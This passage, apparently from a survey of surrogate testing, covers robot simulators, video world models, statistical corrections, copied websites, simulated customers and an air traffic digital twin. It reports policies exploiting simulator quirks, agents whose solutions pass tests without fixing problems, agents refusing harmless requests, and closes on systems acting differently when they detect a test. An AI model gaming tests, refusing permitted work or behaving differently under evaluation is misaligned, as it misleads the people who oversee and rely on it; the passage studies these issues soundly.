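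Suppose four policies succeed in 80, 78, 50 and 20 percent of real trials. A simulator that ranks only the best two in the wrong order has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the real results, and so does one that reverses only the worst two. But the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.01 for the first simulator and 0.15 for the second, because it weights ranking errors by the difference in real success. Choosing the wrong policy from the best two lowers the real success rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 30 for the worst two.

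Researchers have no standard measure of whether a controller fails in the same ways on the surrogate and the target. Some label the failures on both and compare how often each type occurs. Others change the lighting, the objects or the instructions and check whether the same changes reduce performance the most on both.

### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room in 3D and ran the same 405 tests of nine navigation policies in the real room and in a simulated copy. Each policy drove a small wheeled robot three times along each of five routes, in each of three arrangements of cardboard obstacles. The real runs took about 40 hours.

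In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, but the real robot stopped on contact. Some of the policies, which were trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, had learned to cut corners by sliding, so their routes effectively passed through walls.

Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator with its settings from a 2019 public competition, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

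The researchers then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no random error, rising to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score. The number of misordered pairs fell to five, and the average error in the route score fell from 0.14 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simulator with perfect movement predicted the real robot's scores better than the one with random movement error, even though real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not have matched their robot. If so, modeling the error inaccurately made the predictions worse than leaving it out.

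The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the best of 22 settings by comparing them with the real results of the same nine policies, so some of the gain may be luck that wouldn't carry over to a tenth policy. But the change to sliding has a clear physical reason, so most of the gain should carry over.

### SIMPLER and the policies that came after it

SIMPLER, the set of simulated environments that Li and colleagues built for robot arms, avoids part of this problem. The policies tested in it learned from recordings of real robots and ran in the simulator only during the test, so they could not have learned its quirks in training.

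The researchers tried to reduce two kinds of mismatch between the simulation and the real setup. To match the arm's movements, they sent recorded commands to the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path, much as VISTA's engineers overlay response curves. To match what the cameras see, they put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

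Across six policies and three groups of tasks, surrogate scores had an average correlation of 0.924 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.056. Measuring how well a policy reproduces recorded actions it hasn't seen takes fewer resources, but that measure had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

Partial visual matching may make prediction worse. In a smaller test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching. It worsened to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched robot arm. The researchers suspect that an inconsistent image disrupts a policy more than one that is artificial throughout. Three policies are too few to prove this, but the result is a reason not to assume that every step towards realism improves prediction.

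SIMPLER also predicted a weakness, and as with the NT-33A and the M2-F2, the prediction came before the test on the target, here a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the original arm texture but succeeded 29 percent of the time with one of the adjusted textures, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the texture. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, which again hurt Octo-Base's performance more than RT-1-X's.

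Later tests were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's accuracy depended on the policy. One policy did very badly at putting a simulated eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded with a real one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using nine tabletop tasks and five newer policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. The average Spearman correlation with the real ranking was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

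The robot and the tasks were also different, so these figures don't show that SIMPLER has become less accurate with age. The ranking from real trials is uncertain too, because each policy had about 45 trials for each type of change, which gives a standard error of 7 or 8 points on a success rate near 50 percent. Two unrelated rankings of five policies would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time.

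The same experiments compare what made the policies fail. Each change in the table has a score from 0 (hurt a policy least) to 1 (hurt it most), averaged over the five policies.

| What changed | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
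| Objects to be handled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |

An engineer who relied on VLA-Arena would first train the policy on unusual layouts, although unfamiliar objects did more harm on the real robot. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the ranking from real-robot tests exactly when only the wording of the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. A simulator's predictive validity therefore applies only to a particular use, just as a flight simulator's fidelity rating applies only to a particular task.

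The researchers also gave the policies a little extra training in REALM before testing them there, which raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. The extra training may remove failures caused only by the simulator's unfamiliar look. But the score then measures an adjusted copy of the policy, and too much extra training taught the policies fixed movements that hid how well they coped with change.

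Some recent physics simulators predict real scores better. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real trials and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and the correlation was positive but much less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies at several levels of difficulty. Including easy and hard versions of a task widens the range of scores, which raises the correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish between two similar policies.

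### Tests inside generated video

Physics simulators take a lot of manual work and handle liquids and soft objects poorly. Many researchers now use a *video world model* instead, a neural network that has learned from video how scenes change. It takes the robot's current camera image and the policy's next commands, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images as if they came from its cameras. The network contains no equations of motion, so it can generate realistic-looking video that is physically wrong.

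*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used a video model to test eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy for a two-armed robot, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use it to choose a version, but not to predict how often that version would succeed.

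The researchers then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and the toys the least. The correlation was 0.86, but if it was calculated from only those four conditions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 14 percent of the time.

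The researchers also used edited images to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props. These findings are useful for understanding how the policy fails, but the researchers don't report how many of the predicted dangers did not occur in reality. The model was also limited to eight-second episodes, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

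Other video models err in the opposite direction. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy. One reason, according to *DreamTrue* (2026), is that existing models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. The paper's own model reduced the average absolute error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The remaining errors mostly cancelled out, with a signed average of 0.4 points. The paper used a physics simulator as the reference, so a real robot could add further error. No standard correction can turn a score from generated video into a real one, because the direction of the bias differs between models.

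How researchers run a test also matters. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983, one of the highest for a video model, from a comparison of six policies over 90 matched sessions each. The model generated results from each policy's recorded commands, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. The test therefore left out the feedback through which a small error in one image changes the next command. If the commands have to come from a real run, the method also can't replace that run.

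*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that in a closed-loop test, the same policy can issue different commands in different world models. Quevedo, Liang and Yang ran such tests in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) and found that their model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble showing realistic contact with objects.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, supports judging these models by their predictions. It studied seven video models and 324,000 generated segments, joined into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. People scored the episodes from 0 to 3, giving 2 to a distorted video with the correct outcome and 1 to a convincing video with the wrong outcome. The best evaluators were the models that kept following the robot's commands over a long episode, rather than those with the most realistic frames.

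Extra information in training can make scores on a surrogate better predictors of real success. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision on the state of the scene raised the average correlation between the two from 0.602 to 0.885. The gain was large for handling test tubes and blocks but very small for a Rubik's Cube, where the original model was already close to its best possible score.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 between scores in generated and real trials, and a close match between the types of failure in each. The study had only 20 real trials per policy, so a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Generating more video can't reduce that uncertainty if the video is used only to produce another score for comparison.

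### Combining a few real trials with many surrogate trials

A statistical method called *control variates* uses surrogate trials to estimate the policy's average score on the target more precisely from the same number of target trials. Engineers run the policy on the target n times and repeat each trial on the surrogate from the same starting conditions. They also run the policy on the surrogate many more times, so they know its average score there, μ, almost exactly.

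Suppose the robot succeeds in 12 of 20 real trials. From the same 20 starting conditions, the surrogate succeeds in those 12 trials and two others, a rate of 70 percent, but it averages 60 percent over thousands of runs. The 20 conditions were apparently easier than usual, so the robot's measured rate of 60 percent is probably too high as well, and the method lowers it.

If F is the score in a real trial and G the score in its surrogate copy, the estimate is

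average of F − β·(average of G − μ)

where β sets the size of the correction. Over many repetitions the term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, even if the surrogate's own scores are badly wrong. If σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations of the scores and r is their correlation across matched trials, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_F² − 2·β·r·σ_F·σ_G + β²·σ_G²) / n

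Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = r·σ_F/σ_G. Putting that back into the formula leaves

σ_F²·(1 − r²) / n

An estimate from the real trials alone would have a variance of σ_F²/n, so using the surrogate multiplies the variance by 1 − r². In the example, r is 0.80 and β is 0.86. The estimate falls from 60 to about 51 percent, and its standard error falls from 11 to about 6.5 percentage points.

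With only m extra surrogate runs, engineers don't know μ exactly. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the factor then becomes 1 − r²·m/(m + n). The table shows how many ordinary real trials would be as informative as 20 matched ones.

| Correlation across matched trials | Worth of 20 real trials, surrogate average known | Worth with 80 extra surrogate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
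| 0.5 | 27 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 57 |

The correlation here is across the trials of one policy, whereas the robot studies above mostly report correlations across policies. The two can be very different. For example, if a policy succeeds half the time on both the surrogate and the robot, but in unrelated trials, the surrogate predicts its success rate perfectly and the correlation across trials is zero. A published correlation of 0.9 across policies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator can make 20 trials as informative as 105.

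The method has worked best in driving. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs recorded road scenes, so each simulated drive closely matched a real one. At intersections, the correlation between simulated and real values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. Using 138 real scenes and 781 extra simulated ones cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9 percent. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would have taken 807 real scenes.

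The same researchers had almost no success with a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk in simulation. The correlation between its real and simulated errors in speed was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3 percent. They then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But training the network used 50 of the 200 matched trials, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

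*Prediction-powered inference* takes the average score over many surrogate runs and adds the average difference between real and surrogate scores in the matched trials. This is the control-variate estimate with β fixed at 1. If real and surrogate scores have equal variance and μ is known, the variance of the estimate is 2·(1 − r) times that of the average over the real trials alone. The method therefore reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5, and increases it if r is below 0.5.

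*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy food. With 60 matched trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter for one policy, where the correlation was 0.72, and by about a fifth for another, where the correlation was 0.59.

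When the researchers left out the hardest of that second policy's four starting positions, the correlation dropped from 0.59 to −0.05 and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The simulator had correctly predicted that one position was hard, but not which of the remaining trials would fail. Engineers who hope to run fewer real trials should therefore measure the correlation in the conditions they care about before running thousands of simulations.

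Engineers also need to check that their margins of error are reliable, since even a narrow interval is misleading if it misses the true value more often than it should. Badithela and colleagues used a form of prediction-powered inference whose intervals keep their stated confidence even with few trials. With control variates, this is guaranteed only for large samples, because engineers have to estimate the variance from the same small set of data. In a test that used one simulator in place of reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the researchers added simulated trials.

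Matching trials can be impractical, since nobody can place two blocks on a real table exactly where they were in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matched runs with a network that predicts the score from a picture of the starting conditions. The network can learn from simulations, other places or older versions of the policy, and the real trials then correct its bias. For a driving policy with five earlier versions, this reduced the variance by 38.4 percent, although a detailed simulation stood in for real driving. The trials used in the final estimate must still come from the conditions in which the policy will be used.

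### Selection on the surrogate

A correlation measured on past policies may not hold for new ones, especially if someone has used the surrogate to choose or train them. Choosing alone makes the surrogate score of the chosen policy too high. Suppose policies differ in real skill with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each also has an advantage or disadvantage peculiar to the surrogate with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between surrogate and target scores is then 0.89. If a developer picks the policy with the highest surrogate score out of 100, that policy will score about 28 points above average on the surrogate but only about 22 on the target. It is still a good choice, but its surrogate score is about 6 points too high.

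Training can do more damage, because it rewards tricks as much as skills if both raise the score. Among the policies behind the 0.89 correlation, tricks accounted for little of the difference in scores. After long training on the surrogate, they may account for most of it, as they did for the robots that slid along walls. The surrogate also can't rank policies once they all score close to 100 percent.

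A surrogate with tighter limits than the real aircraft can keep a policy from relying on manoeuvres the aircraft can't make, but the policy can still fail if the aircraft responds differently to commands. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Boeing's engineers limited the simulated aircraft to turns of 3 degrees per second, although the real one could manage 5. The policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. But when the engineers connected the policy's commands directly to the vehicle's controller, the difference in dynamics caused oscillations, so they had to convert the commands into a series of waypoints for the existing controller to follow.

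Developers can train a policy on one surrogate and keep another for the final test. The final test exposes tricks that work only on the training surrogate, but not errors that both surrogates share. It also stops working if developers repeatedly change the policy in response to its results.

Control variates and prediction-powered inference offer a stronger defence, because they use real trials of the policy about to be deployed. If that policy has learned to exploit the surrogate, the matched trials reveal the difference, and the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies a similar correction during training, so real data can offset the simulator's errors before the policy learns to exploit them. The researchers reset the simulator to each state recorded on the real system and repeat the action, which test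 pilots can't do with a host aircraft in the air.

All these corrections require the target to exist, so engineers couldn't have used them when the X-62A imitated the Fury, which hadn't been built yet. They could have used the correlation from an earlier pair of aircraft, but only by assuming it held for the new pair.

Rare failures can go undetected even when real trials are available. Suppose a policy succeeds in all 20 real trials and all 20 matched surrogate trials, and in 99.9 percent of a million further surrogate runs. Either method then gives an estimate of 99.9 percent. But if the real success rate were 95 percent, because of a failure that the surrogate can't reproduce, the policy would still have a 36 percent chance of passing all 20 real trials, and the matched trials would then show no difference between the surrogate and the real system. To show with 95 percent confidence that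 a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, engineers would need about 3,000 real trials without a failure.

Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates average performance, not the worst cases. To find the worst cases, engineers can search for failures on the surrogate and then try to reproduce them on the target, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with the hand and the laptop. A few real trials are enough to confirm a danger found this way. These trials can't be included directly in an estimate of the average, because the engineers chose them for being dangerous. The search is also limited to failures that the surrogate can produce. Video models are weakest at simulating contact with small objects, and a robot hand has many chances to fail during such contact.

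## Surrogate environments for software agents

A software agent, such as a language model that books flights or repairs code, acts by clicking, typing and sending messages. Developers can therefore build its surrogate environment entirely in software. They may copy a website, set up a mock database, have a language model play the customer, or make a *digital twin*, a simulation that engineers match to a real system using data recorded from it.

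The premises of a surrogate test apply here too, but it can be hard to separate the premise that the model of the target is correct from the premise that the surrogate follows the model. A host aircraft can fail to follow a correct model of its target, but a software copy of a shop does what its code specifies, so any difference from the real shop comes from what its builders wrote or left out. A language model playing a customer is more like a host aircraft, because it has tendencies, such as politeness, that may not be in its instructions.

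### Copied websites

*WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 copies of real websites, which 57 volunteers built with coding agents in about five months. Nobody could copy the whole of Amazon, so each copy includes the pages, data and functions that its test tasks need, plus some plausible wrong choices. The copies leave out changing content and personalised pages, and replace interactive maps and live tickers with simplified or static versions.

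Volunteers compared each copy with the original and carried out its tasks. In a pilot check of 26 copies, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The reviewers are among the paper's authors, so the check wasn't independent.

*WebHarbor* compares four agents' scores on the live websites used in WebVoyager, an established benchmark, with their scores on its own copies of those sites. At least one live score, Qwen3-VL-4B's, comes from an earlier paper, so the two tests may have differed in more than the websites.

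| Agent | Success on live sites (%) | Success on copies (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

All four agents scored higher on the copies than on the live sites, by 11 points on average, and finished in the same order. A random order of four agents would match the live ranking one time in 24, so the agreement is some evidence that the copies rank agents correctly. But Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by only 1.7 on the copies.

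*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of interference. About 22 percent of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date, and bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in another live benchmark. An out-of-date task is a fault in the live test, but bot detection will also block the agent in real use. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes the related point that failures on a live site mix the agent's limits with the site's restrictions. *WebFactory* (2026) reports checking every live task by hand within 24 hours before testing, which removes out-of-date tasks but does not prevent sites from blocking the agent.

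The ranking did not hold for every pair of agents in *WebHarbor*. OpenWebRL-4B, a small agent trained on live websites, scored 74 percent on WebVoyager, while the version it started from scored 60 percent. On *WebHarbor*'s own 306 test tasks, OpenWebRL-4B scored 20 percent and the earlier version scored 29 percent. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen the earlier version, even though it did worse on the live sites.

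The tasks are a more likely cause of the reversal than the copying. About a third of *WebHarbor*'s tasks require a login and about a third change stored data, whereas WebVoyager mostly asks agents to find information. The same reversal appears on WebArena, an older set of artificial sites. If the tasks are the cause, the premise about test conditions failed. *WebHarbor* is also becoming too easy to rank the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra passes 87 percent of it by one scoring method and 95 percent by another.

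*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real websites. An agent fills in a real order form or job application, and a browser extension blocks only the final request that would submit it. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of the 153 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent.

The same models score far higher on benchmarks that use artificial sites, but the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how inaccurate any copy is. The reasons for failure are more useful to a developer. Anti-bot systems stopped some agents, and other agents refused a harmless request or gave up before the final step. The method can't show what happens after submission, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a payment they couldn't safely block.

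Builders can put some of these obstacles back. The generated sites in *WebForge* (2026) include pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. Saved copies of real pages have a different limitation. As *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out, the agent can't explore freely, because it can reach only the pages that were saved.

### Simulated customers and mock databases

The benchmark τ-bench combines two surrogates. A mock database stands in for the records of an airline or a shop, and a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent under test talks to the customer and uses software tools to edit the database. A program then compares the final records with the expected ones.

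In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent, the database and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose language models tried as customers, up to 77.8 percent.

Differences between the simulated and human conversations may explain the error. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give order numbers and other details at the start, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. The error ran in the opposite direction for four models trained to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complex instructions, not to greater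 realism.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of the error also depends on the task. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with a simulated customer. They chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always passed, and gave them to people in four countries. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 31 percent of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39 percent at those it had passed three times out of five.

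The first gap may come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30 percent on a task will fail it five times in a row about one time in six, so some tasks that looked impossible were probably only hard. The second gap is more convincing because the agent averaged about 68 percent over all the shop tasks, so repeating the simulation would more likely have raised the 60 percent figure than lowered it.

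Averaged over all difficulty levels, the agent succeeded 45 percent of the time with Americans and 50 percent in simulation, the latter figure being a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. At individual levels, the error averaged 15 points. It was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 percent success) than for speakers of Standard American English (51 percent). Changing only the language model that played the customer raised the agent's score on the full set of tasks from 67 to 76 percent. As with Grantham's ground simulator, no fixed correction would work, because the errors are so uneven.

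The program that checks the database also stands in for a judgement of whether the customer got what they needed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people called 70.6 percent of the failed conversations successful, and 33 percent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. If these figures apply to the 63.6 percent that passed, the program's results matched people's judgements in about 53 percent of conversations, which is no better than chance. Yet the overall success rates would be similar, 64 percent by the program's check and 68 percent by people's judgement, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the disagreement.

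Neither judgement is clearly right. A customer can't see whether the agent edited the correct record, and the program can reject a valid solution that its developers didn't expect. Later audits also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent, by checking whether the customer followed the benchmark's instructions. This tests the second premise, that the language model reproduces the customer its instructions describe. A simulated customer could pass and still be easier to serve than a real one if the instructions describe too simple a customer.

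Making a simulator more lifelike can also make it a worse predictor. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, and some of its behaviour became more like people's. But on 50 tasks, its average error in predicting the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. Partial visual matching had a similar effect in the SIMPLER robot simulator. The people in these experiments are also an imperfect standard, because they were paid to play customers and had no flight or refund of their own at stake.

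### Benchmark tasks and real work

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its solution. In real use, a project maintainer reads the code and decides whether to accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

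The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose solutions were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 percent. The adjusted rates were still 24 points below the automatic scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Maintainers objected to poor style, damage elsewhere in the program, and sometimes solutions that passed the tests without fixing the problem.

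The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a solution after review. The result shows that the tests overstate how often a first attempt is acceptable, but it does not show how often an agent would succeed after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and these may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR's maintainers looked for this in 27 problems and found it in one, so the benchmark's error in this sample mostly favoured the agents.

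Other studies observe agents in real projects. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), projects accepted 54 percent of the changes that agents proposed to make software faster, compared with 73 percent of people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days. Projects undid changes by the agent Codex about half as often as people's, and changes by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents didn't differ clearly from people. Acceptance rates and later reversals can therefore give different impressions of an agent's quality. People also choose which work to give an agent, so part of any difference may come from the work.

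### Air traffic control agents in a digital twin

For most of these surrogates, nobody has stated how far they may differ from the target. Project Bluebird has done so for its digital twin of British airspace, which it built to train and test agents that give instructions to aircraft. The project is a partnership between the air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

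Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026) used it to give two agents a version of the exam that trainee controllers take at NATS's college. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew partly from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that keep aircraft apart. Neither is a learned policy, but the same assessment could test one.

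Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that the researchers had held back from development. An instructor watched each run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then decided whether each was satisfactory. The exam left out radio communication and human factors, and it fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

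To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which indicates considerable disagreement, but they were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

The exam depends on the aircraft conflicts that instructors designed into each exercise. If the twin made an aircraft climb too slowly, it might remove a conflict or create a new one. The researchers therefore took recordings of trainees on the college's simulator, gave the twin the same instructions at the same times, and compared the flight paths. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts. Each limit is half the minimum separation controllers must maintain.

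| Exercise | Recorded runs | Aircraft within the limits (%) | Mean horizontal error (nautical miles) | Mean vertical error (flight levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Fewer than 8 percent of aircraft exceeded the limits in any exercise, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand to confirm that they wouldn't add or remove a conflict.

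The limits apply to each aircraft separately, but a conflict involves two. If two aircraft each drift 2.5 miles towards the other, both stay within the limit, but a 5-mile gap between them disappears. The measured errors are more reassuring, because two average errors together would change the gap by only about half a mile.

The comparison has the same weakness as overlaying VISTA's response curves, because it replayed recorded instructions and so couldn't show what would happen when an agent gave instructions that no trainee had given. It also excluded aircraft that had been given instructions the twin and the agents don't use.

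The target in this comparison was a simulator, so the match is weak evidence about real traffic. For real sectors the twin uses a different flight model, which *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) compares with a week of real flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the model's average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute. That is 44 percent smaller than the error of the industry's standard model, but an error of that size, if sustained, would take an aircraft past the exam's vertical limit in 53 seconds. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim that it is.

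Both agents, Falcon and Hawk, failed the exam in January 2025. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. After its developers revised the rules, Hawk retook the exam in August and failed again because it was unsatisfactory in safety, though it was satisfactory in everything else.

The assessors' comments record no case in which either agent let two aircraft come too close. But controllers must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller did nothing more, and both agents sometimes failed to do so. A program that counted only how often aircraft came too close would have given both agents perfect safety scores. Cooper and Harper's warning about relying on measured precision applies here too, although the assessors were judging the controller instead of the aircraft.

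Computing speed also affected the result. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, a NATS researcher says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could keep up with the exam in real time. The researcher attributes the agent's failure to this limit and expects more efficient code to fix it. The exam therefore tested the agent, its code and its computer together.

### What carries over from flight testing

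Keane and colleagues write that how a twin's accuracy should be measured depends on its purpose, much as a flight simulator's fidelity rating depends on the task. The other parallels with flight testing are inferences, not conclusions of these studies.

Demanding tasks seem to expose mismatch that easy ones hide, as offset landings did for pilots. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained an agent on a web simulated by a language model, then tested it on 150 tasks in a real browser, although the pages were still artificial. Training raised the success rate by 26 points on easy tasks but by only 9 on hard ones. The agent may have learned less about the hard tasks, so this difference isn't a clean measure of mismatch. Still, a developer who had tested only easy tasks in the browser would have overestimated the benefit of training.

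Delays and interfaces are worth measuring too. Keane and colleagues want messages between the twin and an agent to arrive within one radar update, ideally about six seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in six seconds. For web agents, the interface can affect results more than the difference between a copied website and the original. On *WebHarbor*'s test, GPT-5.5 passed 27 percent of tasks with one program connecting it to the browser and 80 percent with another. The same change lowered GPT-4.1's pass rate from 26 percent to 1 percent. A developer who tests an agent with one such program and releases it with another is releasing a different controller from the one tested.

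Developers should also increase an agent's exposure to the real environment in steps, as engineers do with aircraft. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. If the human and simulated trials are matched, developers can also use them for the statistical corrections that robotics researchers apply. Blocking only the final request, as *ClawBench* does, is a further step towards real use.

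For air traffic control, Project Bluebird plans a shadow trial, in which an agent would work from live data. The digital twin receives this data but sends nothing back, so the trial could test how the agent handles real traffic but not how the traffic responds to its instructions. A cautious way to test that response would be to have an agent propose instructions for a human controller to accept or reject. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes studies of the agents Hawk and Falcon in this role.

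Other parts of the aviation method don't carry over. Engineers can write equations for an aircraft, even if they disagree about the constants, but there is no agreed model of a customer or a website. The people a simulator is meant to imitate also differ from one another. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of real people, the agent's success rates differed between groups by about 8 points on average within a difficulty level. The difference between people and GPT-4o, one of the closest simulators on this measure, was about 10 points.

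Tests of software agents also lack a frequency scale. If an aircraft follows stick movements at 2 and 4 radians per second, an engineer can make a good guess about how it will respond at 3. Clicks and sentences have no such order, so developers can't test a few cases and infer the rest. An agent might cope with a completely redesigned page and then fail because someone renamed a button.

Software agents also have no counterpart to the MUAD envelope. The 2.5-mile and 5-level limits come closest, but instructors chose them to preserve the conflicts in an exam, not to describe how much error an agent can tolerate. Developers could gradually make a copied site slower or a simulated customer less forthcoming until the agent fails, just as engineers can add delay until a policy fails. They would have to repeat the measurements for each new version of the agent.

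## When the system under test can tell the surrogate from the target

The fifth premise of a surrogate test is that the controller doesn't act differently because it is on the surrogate. Pilots, learned flight policies and language-model agents can all break this premise, each for a different reason. For example, if developers slow down a copied website until an agent fails, they learn how much mismatch the agent can tolerate, but the agent may also realize from the slowness that the website is a copy.

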